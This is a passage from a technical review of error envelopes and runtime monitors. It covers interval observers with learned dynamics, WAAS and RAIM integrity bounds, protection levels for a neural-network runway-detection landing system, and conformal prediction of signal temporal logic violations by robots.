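With two state variables, e₁ would have to pass through zero before becoming negative. There, its own term in the equation is zero, leaving e₁′ = m₁₂e₂ + r₁. Since e₂ and r₁ are non-negative, e₁ cannot fall further if m₁₂ is also non-negative. The same argument works for any number of variables, so the condition is that every off-diagonal entry of M is non-negative. Control engineers call such a matrix Metzler and the error dynamics cooperative. The diagonal entries don't affect the ordering, but M must also be stable, meaning that the errors decay to zero when r is zero. Otherwise, the envelope may widen without limit.

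Stability does not guarantee the ordering. Suppose M has rows (−1, −1) and (0, −1), r is zero, and the initial errors are 0 and 1. Both errors decay to zero, which would be fine for a point estimate. But e₁ equals −te⁻ᵗ, so the upper bound on x₁ is below the true value at every t > 0, and is 0.37 too low at t = 1.

A change of coordinates can fix this. If the observer tracks −x₁ instead of x₁, the negative entry becomes positive and the condition holds. In the original variables, the upper estimate of x₁ depends on the lower estimate of x₂, because a larger x₂ pushes x₁ down. Other systems need coordinates that mix the variables, and converting the intervals back widens them. The wrapping effect has the same cause, but here the widening happens only when the observer converts its result, so it need not compound from step to step.

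A fixed change of coordinates cannot always make the error dynamics Metzler. A two-by-two Metzler matrix always has real eigenvalues, so two errors that spiral towards zero cannot meet this condition unless the engineer chooses a different gain L that removes the oscillation.

### Bounding a function from samples

So far b_low and b_high have been given. When engineers learn the dynamics from data, b becomes an unknown function f of the state, and its bounds have to come from samples. Because f could take any value between samples, engineers usually also assume a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast f can change. With a constant of 2, moving x by 0.1 changes f by at most 0.2.

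Suppose a sample at x = 1.0 gives f = 0.5 to within 0.05. The function can change by at most 0.4 between x = 1.0 and x = 1.2, so its value at 1.2 lies in [0.05, 0.95]. A second sample, f = 0.7 at x = 1.3 with the same accuracy, limits the value at 1.2 to [0.45, 0.95]. The observer keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

If the true constant is 3, the first sample only justifies [−0.15, 1.15]. Suppose f rises from 0.5 at x = 1.0 to 1.1 at x = 1.2, then falls back to 0.5 at x = 1.4. Samples at 1.0 and 1.4 are both 0.5, which would fit even a flat function. The interval computed for x = 1.2 is still [0.05, 0.95], which excludes the true value, and these samples don't reveal the error. A sample at 1.2 would have revealed it, because the rise from 1.0 implies a slope of at least 2.5 even after allowing for noise. Samples can therefore refute a Lipschitz constant but cannot confirm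 one.

Tight bounds also need a lot of data. To keep the interval for f no wider than 0.2 in this example, every point must be within 0.025 of a sample. That takes 20 samples per unit of length in one dimension, but a regular grid over a unit cube in four dimensions needs about 2.6 million. An observer that collects samples as it runs will have tight bounds only in familiar conditions.

### Learning while the observer runs

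Learning during operation can break the ordering argument. Efimov, Raïssi and Zolghadri (2010) noted in *Adaptive Set Observers Design for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* that an observer that is cooperative with fixed parameters may lose that property once it also estimates the parameters. They worked out extra conditions that restore valid intervals, but only for noise-free sensors.

*Computationally Efficient State and Model Estimation via Interval Observers* (Khajenejad and Jin, 2025) allows bounded noise and uses the Lipschitz method. It assumes that most of the system's equations are known, but that an unknown input d acts on the state and its next value is an unknown function h of the state and d. The observer uses its own past intervals as data. Each sample's location is the midpoint of an interval, and its value is the interval for d, with an added margin because the true location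 could be elsewhere in the box. To bound h at the current step, the observer finds the corner of the current box farthest from each stored sample and computes the Lipschitz limits there. It then keeps the tightest limits.

Khajenejad and Jin prove that these intervals always contain the state and that the learned bounds on h tighten as data accumulate. Both results need a correct Lipschitz constant, which they assume is known, though they refer to an earlier method for estimating it. If the constant is too small, an interval can miss the true value, and storing that interval as a sample can distort later bounds.

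Their test is a simulated predator–prey model with two state variables and one unknown input, d. The observer processed 2,000 steps in 0.2 seconds, while the authors stopped their earlier method after almost ten hours. On a 250-step run, the observer took 0.12 seconds and the earlier method took 1,081 seconds, but the earlier method gave tighter intervals. All three variables had a sensor accurate to 0.1, although the one for d measured its sine, so nothing in the test was as hard to infer as the level of the last water tank. The proof that the intervals stay bounded also requires a Lipschitz constant below 1. It does not apply to this example because h, as written, sets the next value of d to the present value plus a small change, and so has a slope of 1 in d.

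*Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks instead of a Lipschitz bound. In the paper's simulation, five sensor nodes monitor a system with four variables. Each node reads one variable and passes its interval estimates to the next node around a ring. Each node also has an upper and a lower network for the unknown part of the dynamics, and adjusts their weights as readings arrive. The paper also gives a method for finding suitable coordinates when a system fails the ordering condition, but the simulation did not test this method because the simulated system already met the condition.

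Vu and colleagues prove that the errors and weights stay bounded. To prove that the intervals contain the state, they also assume that the outputs of the two networks bracket the true dynamics whenever the current intervals are valid. They acknowledge that bounded or converging weights do not ensure this. So for the learned part of the model, they assume what a monitor would need to establish. All the weights start at zero, so the bracket is initially a fixed margin on either side of zero. The unknown term for the first variable starts at about 0.18, but the paper does not give the size of the margin.

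In the simulation, the learned networks made the intervals less than a tenth as wide as those of an observer without them. This is weak evidence that the intervals contain the true state. Both networks learn from the same stored data, so they tend towards the same function even if it is wrong. As long as the upper network's output is larger than the lower network's, the upper estimate stays above the lower one, even when the true state is outside the interval. A figure for how often the intervals contained the true state would have helped, but the paper reports only their widths.

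The simulation also breaks a condition of the proof that the errors stay bounded. The proof requires each node to have at least as many sensor outputs as independent unknown terms, but each simulated node has one output and four such terms. The stored data, as the paper defines them, include changes in the full state, which a node with one sensor cannot measure. The paper also gives the length of the run as 25 seconds but reports that the weights settle after 100 to 200 seconds.

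### Point estimates with a proof about their error

Raïssi and Efimov, in *Some recent results on the design and implementation of interval observers*, point out that an interval's centre can be read as a point estimate, with an error equal to the interval's radius. Conversely, a point estimate with a proved error limit is an envelope. Two recent designs start from the point estimate and rely on a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures the size of the error and that the designers prove must shrink.

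Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, assume that the system's matrices are known and combine everything else into one disturbance. A neural network uses the difference between predicted and actual readings to correct estimates of both the state and the disturbance. The proof requires solving a matrix inequality that grows with the network. On a model of the X-29 aircraft, a standard solver solved it for 9 neurons in under a second but could not solve it for 128 or 576.

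Wang and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first penalises the network at sampled errors where the Lyapunov function fails to shrink, and the second adjusts the weights until the full inequality holds. With 576 neurons, training took 895 seconds using both stages and 2,210 seconds using only the second. Using only the first took 100 seconds, but the estimation error was 1.03 m, compared with 0.22 m for both stages, and it did not yield the full certificate.

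The estimates also improved control. In a simulated drone landing, where air trapped beneath the rotors disturbs the flight, the tracking error was 0.15 m with the observer, 0.57 m with an earlier learned method and 2.20 m with a basic controller. A simulated underwater vehicle crossing a field of vortices had an error of 0.05 m, about half its error with a classical observer.

The certificate is less useful as a safety margin. It needs a limit on how fast the disturbance can change. Even with a correct limit, it cannot guarantee that the error shrinks to zero while the disturbance keeps changing, because the disturbance outweighs the correction when the error is very small. Designers can reduce the remaining error by lowering a tuning factor. But the observer divides the gap in the readings by that factor, so a low value would amplify sensor noise, which the equations leave out.

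Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, learn both the dynamics and the observer, and give an explicit error limit. The limit is the sum of four terms: the initial error, which decays over time; a multiple of the largest error in the control input; a multiple of the largest sensor error; and a term for the learned networks' own errors. The last term depends on the worst error of the learned dynamics anywhere in the operating region, so a low average error on test data does not establish it.

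A test by Bae and colleagues on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, shows how demanding this is. Their observer receives only the first variable. After the first second, its root-mean-square error was 0.98, against 1.65 for an earlier learned observer. With their settings, however, the guaranteed limit can fall below 1 only if the learned rate of change is wrong by no more than about 0.012 anywhere in the region, even though the true rate exceeds 1,000 in parts of it. They do not report the worst model error, so there is no guaranteed limit to compare with the measured errors.

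### What an operator could check

Designers can check some of the conditions before deployment. They can verify the signs and eigenvalues of M, as well as Wang and colleagues' matrix inequality, with ordinary calculations. Engineers can measure sensor errors on a test bench, although these errors may change in use. The assumptions about the learned or unknown part are much harder to check.

| Design | Assumption about the unknown part | What an operator could learn in use |
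|---|---|---|
| Khajenejad and Jin | The Lipschitz constant is large enough | Samples may refute it but cannot confirm it |
| Vu and colleagues | The two networks bracket the true dynamics | Little, because the true dynamics depend on states without sensors |
| Wang and colleagues | The disturbance changes no faster than a stated limit | Estimates may suggest a violation, but they come from the observer itself |
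| Bae and colleagues | The worst model error in the region is below a stated limit | Occasional tests with extra instruments could refute it |

As with the zonotopic Kalman filter, an operator can separately check whether each reading was possible given the predicted interval, which would expose some failed assumptions. This check is weakest for variables without sensors, where it is most needed, because such a variable can leave its interval while every reading still looks normal.

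The evidence for learned dynamics comes entirely from simulation, mostly of systems with two to five variables, though the drone model has 12. Bae and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 samples of the full state and its rate of change, which are easy to get from a simulator but would require extra instruments to measure on a real machine. Neither study of learned interval observers tested what happens when the Lipschitz constant is too small or the networks fail to bracket the truth. The distillery reactor is the only physical plant among these examples, and its observer did not use a learned model.

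## Error bounds for a neural network that guides a landing aircraft

Unlike the learned observers, satellite navigation has an envelope with a long record in service. When an aircraft descends through cloud on satellite guidance, its receiver computes a position and a bound on its error. The crew may use the guidance only while the bound is below the alert limit. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus have begun to derive the same kind of bound for a system that locates the runway with a camera and a neural network.

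### How a receiver decides whether to trust its position

Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, distinguishes accuracy from integrity. Accuracy is the usual size of position errors, which aviation mostly expresses as the distance that 95% of them stay within. Integrity is the trust that a user can place in the position, including the system's ability to give a timely warning when the position is unsafe to use. It concerns much rarer errors, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

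The table lists the main requirements for LPV-200, a landing approach guided by satellite down to 200 feet (61 m) above the ground. The requirements come from *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on checking satellite signals.

| Requirement | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usual size of the height error | 95% below 4 m |
| Alert limit | Largest tolerable error | 35 m vertical, 40 m horizontal |
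| Time to alert | Longest permitted delay before a warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | Chance of an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | Chance of losing the service during the approach | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

The receiver's error is a hidden state, so the receiver computes a protection level, a distance that the error exceeds with no more than the permitted probability. It computes one protection level for height and one for horizontal position, and compares each with its alert limit. The service is available while both are below their limits, and availability is the share of time that this holds. A protection level is a calibrated envelope, but its probability comes from a model of the errors rather than from held-out examples.

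In North America, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supports these approaches with the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). Its 38 ground stations receive GPS signals at surveyed antennas, and the system broadcasts corrections and error bounds to aircraft. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, another textbook chapter, gives the vertical protection level as 5.33 times a deliberately large standard deviation for the height error. A normally distributed error with that standard deviation would exceed the protection level about once in ten million cases.

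Engineers know the stations' true positions, so they can measure how well the bounds work. The table shows selected sites from the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025. The third column gives the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level, and the fourth gives the highest ratio of vertical error to protection level in the quarter. The error figures cover only periods when the vertical protection level was below 50 m, the limit for a less demanding approach.

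| Site | 95% vertical error | 99% vertical protection level | Highest ratio | LPV-200 availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | 0.84 m | 21.4 m | 0.14 | 99.94% |
| Chicago | 1.07 m | 20.7 m | 0.32 | 99.90% |
| Miami | 1.69 m | 29.5 m | 0.19 | 99.89% |
| Barrow, Alaska | 1.96 m | 33.7 m | 0.31 | 98.93% |
| Mexico City | 1.88 m | 54.0 m | 0.14 | 87.47% |
| Iqaluit, Arctic Canada | 2.32 m | 99.0 m | 0.31 | 92.64% |

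No vertical or horizontal error at any site exceeded 38% of its protection level. The FAA also reports that since WAAS opened to the public in August 2000, no error has exceeded its protection level for longer than the 6.2 seconds allowed for a correction.

Such wide bounds reduce availability. The largest vertical error of the quarter, 11.1 m, occurred at Iqaluit during a disturbance of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals. The ratio at that moment implies a protection level of about 45 m, so LPV-200 was unavailable even though the actual error was less than a third of the 35 m limit, which in a monitor would count as a false alarm.

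### Why the bounds are so wide

The highest vertical ratio in the quarter, 0.32 at Chicago, corresponds to 1.7 of the standard deviations in the protection-level formula. If height errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, about 9% of them would be larger than this. Most of the width therefore covers events that didn't happen that quarter, such as satellite faults and ionospheric disturbances that the ground stations might fail to sample. WAAS adds a margin for such disturbances where its measurements are sparse, mainly at the edges of its coverage. This margin probably contributes to the low availability at Mexico City and Iqaluit.

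The bounds also need some extra width because of how ordinary errors are distributed. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues explain in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* that errors in the measured distances to satellites are generally not normal, especially in the tails. Engineers replace the real distribution with a wider normal one called an overbound. On each side of zero, the overbound must have at least as much probability beyond any given distance as the real distribution does.

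Comparing the two distributions only at the required risk level is not enough, because the position error is a weighted sum of several distance errors. Suppose each error is either +1 or −1 m, with equal chances. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 m has 95% limits of ±1.18 m, which contain every possible error. For the sum of two such independent errors, the normal model gives 95% limits of ±1.66 m, but the true sum is +2 or −2 m half the time. Overbounding excludes the normal model because it gives too little probability to errors of 1 m or more.

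An overbound remains valid for sums of errors if the real errors are independent, symmetric about zero and single-peaked. According to *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (2025), real errors never fully meet the conditions of symmetry and zero average. Its proposed method drops the symmetry and single-peak conditions but still requires independence, and it multiplies the protection level by an inflation factor. The tails also remain a problem, because any sample is finite and a normal distribution has very thin tails. Trilles and colleagues therefore describe enforcing the overbound only out to a chosen distance, somewhat beyond the one that corresponds to the required risk.

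### Checking measurements against one another

WAAS can detect many satellite faults because its stations are at known positions. A receiver without such a network has to compare its measurements with one another, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver finds the position that best fits all the measurements, then tests the residuals, which are the differences between the actual measurements and those expected at that position.

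Suppose three altimeters read 100, 100 and 110 m, and each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m. The best estimate is their average, 103.3 m, which leaves residuals of −3.3, −3.3 and +6.7 m. The square root of the sum of their squares is 8.2 m. If all three altimeters were working normally, it would exceed 4.8 m only once in 100,000 cases, so at least one is almost certainly faulty. Like an empty set in a set recursion, this result reveals an inconsistency but doesn't identify its cause.

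If all three altimeters read 10 m too high, their average is also 10 m too high, but the residuals are no larger than usual because the readings match those of an aircraft with working altimeters flying 10 m higher. In general, the part of a fault that a change of position could explain moves the solver's estimate, and the rest appears as residuals. A fault that a change of position could fully explain can therefore move the estimate by any distance without triggering the test.

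*Advanced RAIM* calls a fault in one satellite a narrow fault, and a fault with a common cause that affects several satellites of one system a wide fault. A narrow fault usually makes the satellite's measurements inconsistent with those from the other satellites. In the worst case, a wide fault looks exactly like a change of position. GLONASS, the Russian navigation system, has had two wide faults, including one in which some satellites used a different clock reference from the others. Advanced RAIM receivers guard against wide faults by comparing satellites from separately run systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. Aviation engineers consider a wide fault across different systems unlikely enough to ignore.

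### From runway corners to a position

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the residual test to a camera. The runway's corners take the place of satellites because their positions on the ground are known.

1. A neural network receives an image cropped to the runway. For each of the four corners, it predicts a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, each with a standard deviation.
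2. A solver searches for the aircraft's pose, its position and orientation, from which the known corners would appear closest to the predicted pixels. Uncertain corners count for less.
3. The program projects the known corners back into the image from that pose and measures how far they fall from the predictions, in units of the predicted standard deviations.
4. If these residuals are too large for ordinary noise, it rejects the output.

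The training penalises the network more heavily the less probable the true corner position was under its prediction. This discourages both confident mistakes and unnecessarily large uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues trained on 10,093 runway images and validated on 1,261. They tested three standard networks, whose average error ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The network with the 0.8-pixel error, which they used for the remaining tests, had a typical predicted standard deviation of about 1 pixel.

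The predicted spreads matched the actual errors well but were slightly too small. For safety-critical use, Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. This applies only to images like those in the validation set. On unfamiliar images, the network can predict a small spread yet make a large error, so they add the residual test.

On a real example, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To test detection, they reproduced this mistake by shifting the far end by 184 m in all the validation images. No plausible pose fits both correct near corners and such a badly misplaced far end, so the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. The paper doesn't report a miss rate or test smaller shifts, which would be harder to detect.

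Valentin and colleagues also warn that detection gets worse as the corners' pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual. This is the camera's equivalent of a wide fault. It is a serious concern because one network predicts all four corners from one image, so glare, rain on the lens or an unfamiliar runway could affect them together.

### A protection level for the camera

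A fault may be present even when an output passes the residual test. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the pose error that such an undetected fault could cause.

Four corners with two coordinates each give eight measurements. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two measurements for checking. If one corner is wrong, the other three supply six measurements, just enough to determine the pose. If two are wrong, the remaining four measurements are too few. The method can therefore cover a fault in any one corner but not in two at once. Covering two faults requires at least five points.

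The calculation proceeds as follows, with the settings from the paper's case study.

1. List the fault hypotheses. Each one names a set of faulty corners, whose predictions may be wrong by any amount in any direction. Errors in the other corners are independent, normally distributed noise.
2. Assign probabilities. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently in 1 image in 10,000. The chance of exactly one faulty corner is then about 4 in 10,000, and the chance of two or more is about 6 in 100 million.
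3. Divide the risk budget, the permitted probability that an error exceeds the protection level without detection. The total is 1 in 100,000. The procedure subtracts the chance of faults it doesn't monitor, then gives half the remainder to ordinary noise and half to single-corner faults. Since a single-corner fault occurs in only 4 images in 10,000, the residual test may miss about 1 in 80 of them.
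4. Set the test's threshold from the permitted rate of false alarms, also 1 in 100,000. With two spare measurements, the threshold is 4.8 standard deviations.
5. Find the largest fault that the test could miss too often. A fault that adds 7.0 standard deviations to the residuals escapes detection 1 time in 80, and larger ones escape less often.
6. For each corner, find the direction of error that moves the pose most for a given residual. The ratio of pose error to residual in that direction is the slope, g.
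7. Add a margin for ordinary noise. The protection level is 7.0g + 4.6s, where g is the steepest slope for any corner and s is the standard deviation of the pose estimate. Each of the six pose variables has its own protection level.

This is the smallest bound that the procedure can justify within its budget. A fault that would move the pose further than this bound leaves a residual so large that the test seldom misses it.

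If one altimeter is wrong by b metres, the average moves by b/3 and the residual is 0.82b, so the slope, the ratio of the two, is 0.41. Under the same budgets and fault probability, the possibility of a fault adds 2.8 m to the noise term of 2.6 m, for a protection level of 5.4 m. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.58 m, and without faults it is within 1.1 m of the truth 95% of the time.

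### What the runway geometry allows

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with one pixel of noise in a 4,000 × 3,000 image. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level was over 700 m along the direction of flight, compared with 24 to 52 m for sideways position and height. When the runway is almost straight ahead, moving forward changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the camera, so the solver can't easily distinguish the two.

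If another instrument supplies the orientation, the solver has only three unknowns, and the protection levels at 2 km fall to just under 140 m along the track, 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. But this calculation assumes the orientation is known exactly. An error in the other instrument would need its own share of the risk budget.

The protection level grows with distance because the runway's corners appear closer together in the image, so a one-pixel error corresponds to a larger change in pose. At 1 km, adding points along the runway's edges reduced the full-pose protection level along the track from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. As the number of points n grows, the noise term shrinks roughly as 1/√n and the fault term shrinks faster, as 1/n^(3/4).

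Adding points also increases the number of pairs that could fail together. With 30 points and the same fault probability, the chance of two or more faults is about 4 in a million, over 40% of the whole budget. Bruvik and colleagues therefore also calculated protection levels that cover double faults. These levels are larger, but the difference shrinks as points are added.

The protection level is proportional to the pixel noise, which is assumed to be one pixel. Valentin and colleagues measured errors of about that size, but their software shrinks an image until the runway fits into a square 224 pixels wide. In the simulated view from 1 km, the runway is roughly 830 pixels tall, so the software would shrink it at least fourfold. If, as seems likely, the measured errors are in pixels of the smaller image, each of those pixels equals four or more in the original, and the protection levels would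 be at least four times as large.

The method also approximates the relation between pose and pixels as a straight line near the estimated pose, which is questionable for the widest bounds. For an aircraft 1 km from an object, moving 400 m further away would shrink the object's image by 29%, but a straight-line approximation predicts 40%. A protection level of 400 m at that distance therefore extends well beyond the region where the approximation is accurate. The paper reports the sizes of the bounds but not how often simulated errors, with or without faults, stayed within them.

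### Whether the assumptions hold for a neural network

Without restrictions on the faults, the protection level is infinite. Errors in the four corners can combine to imitate any change of pose, so the residual test does not limit the pose error. The guarantee depends on the fault list, the fault probabilities and the model of ordinary noise.

The four-corner fault list leaves out errors that affect two corners at once, but the network has already made one, when it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The residual test detected this error, but the protection level doesn't cover double faults. Two faulty corners involve four coordinates, and there are only two spare measurements, so some double faults leave no residual under the straight-line approximation. Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, and that too would usually affect two corners.

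Treating corner faults as independent makes double faults look very rare. If one fault in 40 also affected a second corner, double faults would occur in about 1 image in 100,000 and use up the entire risk budget. The procedure could not then give a finite protection level. Using more points and covering double faults would help with this case, but not with a fault that shifts every point on one edge.

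The probability of 1 in 10,000 per corner is an assumption. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have no fault records like those for satellites, and say that operational use would require a limit on the network's actual fault rate. Even the satellite records contain few faults. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* counts five in GPS clock and orbit data between 2008 and the late 2010s, the worst of which produced errors of over 400 m. *Advanced RAIM* says that past service alone can't justify the low probabilities that receivers need. The satellite operators must also publish commitments on how often faults will begin and how quickly they will remove them.

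A validation set of 1,261 images contains 5,044 corners. Even if all the corners were independent and none were faulty, the set would only show with 95% confidence that the fault rate was below about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, double faults alone would have a probability of about 2 in a million, 11 times the LPV-200 limit of 2 in 10 million. The comparison favours the camera, because the LPV-200 limit applies to a whole approach and the calculation covers a single image. Conformal prediction would not require a fault model, but at this risk level it would need about five million held-out cases.

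The result depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is normal. If the four-corner calculation used a risk budget of 2 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the protection levels would grow by just under a fifth. The increase is so small for such a large reduction in risk only because a normal distribution has very thin tails.

A calibration test can't easily confirm that the tails are this thin. Suppose a pixel error followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its 95% limit would be 2.1 standard deviations, close to the normal distribution's 2.0. But at the 5-in-a-million risk that the case study assigns to noise, the limit would be 8.6 standard deviations instead of 4.6. The validation set contains only about 10,000 pixel coordinates, too few to measure how often such rare errors occur.

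Slight overconfidence also matters more at these risk levels. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, errors exceed the 4.6-standard-deviation noise margin nearly 30 times as often as intended. The fault term provides some slack when no fault is present, but it is meant to cover faults.

Overbounding could replace the network's predicted spread with a more conservative one, but the basic method still requires independent errors. Bruvik and colleagues can include correlations between pixel errors if the sizes of those correlations are known. Nobody has measured them for rare failures, and they may change with weather, lighting and the runway.

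Engineers could collect some of this evidence during ordinary flights. *Advanced RAIM* notes that three years of service history was among the most important evidence for approving LPV-200 approaches with WAAS. An aircraft landing on satellite guidance could run the camera system at the same time and record its errors against a position that is usually accurate to a metre or two. Successive images from one landing are too similar to count as independent cases, so supporting a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner would take roughly 7,500 landings without a corner fault, even if the four corners fail independently. A new version of the network might fail differently, so engineers would have to show that the old record still applied or collect a new one.

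## Forecasting rule violations by robots and software agents

A protection level bounds an error that already exists, but many warnings are useful only if they come before anything has gone wrong. A predictive monitor observes the first part of a run, forecasts the rest, and raises an alarm if the forecast comes too close to breaking a rule. The hidden state here is how well the rest of the run will comply with the rule. Lindemann and colleagues explain that a monitor using only the run so far often cannot yet reach a verdict, and that forecasting lets it reach one sooner. But a learned forecaster can be badly wrong, so the monitor needs a margin for forecast errors.

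### Turning a rule into a number

Researchers usually write the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Suppose a warehouse robot must always stay at least 1 m from a worker for the next 10 seconds. In STL this is

G[0,10] (d ≥ 1),

where d is the distance in metres and G means "always during this interval". The margin at any moment is d − 1. The score of the whole run, known as its robustness, is the smallest margin during the 10 seconds. If the robot's closest approach is 1.8 m, the score is 0.8 m. If it comes within 0.7 m, the score is −0.3 m and the robot has broken the rule.

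"Eventually" takes the largest margin in the interval instead of the smallest, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. A program can therefore reduce a long list of requirements to one number. The number is harder to interpret when a rule mixes quantities, since a rule that limits both distance and speed compares metres with metres per second.

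### From a forecast to a lower bound

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds a monitor on this score. The version without any allowance for changed conditions works as follows.

1. Train a forecaster on recorded runs.
2. Take K further runs, hide everything after a chosen time, and forecast the hidden part.
3. For each run, subtract the true score from the forecast score. A large difference means that the forecast was too optimistic.
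4. Use split conformal prediction on the K differences to find an error threshold C.
5. In a new run, report the forecast score minus C, and raise an alarm unless the result is positive.

With 500 recorded runs and a coverage target of 80%, C is the 401st smallest difference. Suppose C is 0.5 m. If the forecast score for the warehouse robot is 0.8 m, the lower bound is 0.3 m and the monitor raises no alarm.

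Because each run contributes a single number, the bound holds even though successive moments within a run resemble one another, and it covers the whole forecast period at once. However, the guarantee is for one checking time, fixed in advance, and a monitor that repeats the check every second has many chances to be wrong during the same run.

Zhao and colleagues use a target of 80% in nearly all their tests. The 80% is an average over all runs, so if violations are rare, a monitor could meet the target and still miss every one.

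### Allowing for changed conditions

Engineers often calibrate a monitor in a simulator and then use it on a real machine, which breaks exchangeability. The robust version of the method assumes that the two sets of conditions differ by no more than a stated amount, ε. It works with a family of distance measures, but the experiments use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

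If the distance is at most 0.172, an error threshold that holds in 97.2% of simulated runs must hold in at least 80% of real ones. Calibration therefore targets 97.2%. With 500 runs, the threshold moves from the 401st smallest error to the 487th. If that error is 0.9 m, the warehouse robot's lower bound falls from 0.3 m to −0.1 m, which triggers the alarm even though the forecast has not changed.

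When the shift ε reaches the permitted error rate, the calibration would have to cover every possible error, so the threshold becomes infinite. The calibration can therefore tolerate any shift below 0.2 at an 80% target, but only below 0.05 at a 95% target.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of robots, with rules about which of them can communicate. The table covers the main tests from both papers, all simulated. The last column gives the position of the threshold among the sorted calibration errors, without and with the allowance.

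| System | Change after calibration | Allowed shift | Position of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | Standard deviation of the noise rises from 3 to 3.5 ft | 0.142 | 1,601st → 1,885th of 2,000 |
| Robot arm carrying a box | The box's starting area moves 1 cm in two directions | 0.051 | 1,201st → 1,278th of 1,500 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 401st → 487th of 500 |

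Both papers tested the ordinary and robust monitors on the same data. In the F-16 test, only the robust monitor reached 80% coverage. In the drone test, the robust monitor's coverage was centred above 80%, while the ordinary monitor fell short of 80% on a rule that also required one drone to stay in contact with a ground observer.

Two variants of the method compute a separate bound for every part of the rule at every future moment, so an alarm can show which requirement is at risk and when. Their bounds are more conservative, and in the F-16 test they reached 80% even without an allowance. In a drone test with a 70% target, the variants covered all 100 test runs with each of three forecasters, while the direct method covered 78, 69 and 87. The least accurate forecaster produced the 87, because its large errors had led to the loosest bounds.

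### Where the size of the shift comes from

To choose ε for the drones, Zhao and colleagues compared forecast errors before and after the change, using 500 runs from the changed conditions, and drew their test runs from the same 500. They describe this estimate as a way to validate the method, and suggest that in practice ε can be a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control. An operator would need 500 runs from the real machine, with known scores, to estimate ε this way, but could then calibrate on those runs directly and would need no allowance. Without them, the operator has to assume a value for ε.

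Working out the shift limit ε from the physical change is no easier. The theory applies ε to the distribution of whole trajectories, but the experiments measure the shift in one number per run, the forecast's error. This is valid because the threshold depends only on the errors, and their distribution can't shift more than the trajectories' does. But it can shift much less. In the F-16 test, the noise changes at each of 106 time steps, and a direct calculation gives a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between the trajectory distributions, more than twice the maximum allowed for an 80% target. An engineer who knew exactly how the noise had changed and calculated ε from the trajectories would therefore get an infinite threshold.

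For the robot arm, even a 1 cm shift in the box's starting area gave an estimated ε of 0.051, which is too large for a 95% guarantee.

A monitor could report the largest shift under which its verdict still holds, instead of committing to one value. If 485 of the warehouse robot's 500 calibration errors are below 0.8 m, the lower bound stays positive for any shift up to 0.168. Someone still has to judge whether a larger shift is plausible, but the assumption is at least explicit.

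### Several possible futures

A single forecast works poorly when the future could take several distinct forms. A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight. If only the right turn is illegal, a single interval for the car's score has to cover scores from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, so it doesn't help predict which outcome will occur.

In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) compute an interval for each manoeuvre instead. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, generates hundreds of possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts them by manoeuvre, and the monitor takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of each group's scores. It then adjusts each interval by a conformal threshold calibrated only on runs with that manoeuvre.

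The table compares the average total width with that of a single interval on the same simulated data. The coverage target was 90%.

| Rule | Single interval | One interval per manoeuvre or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A signal must settle at the highest of three levels | 23.2 | 10.8 |
| The car must not turn right | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| The car must keep its distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Both car rules, plus distance from a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 |
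| A robot must avoid the obstacles in a room | 1.1 | infinite |

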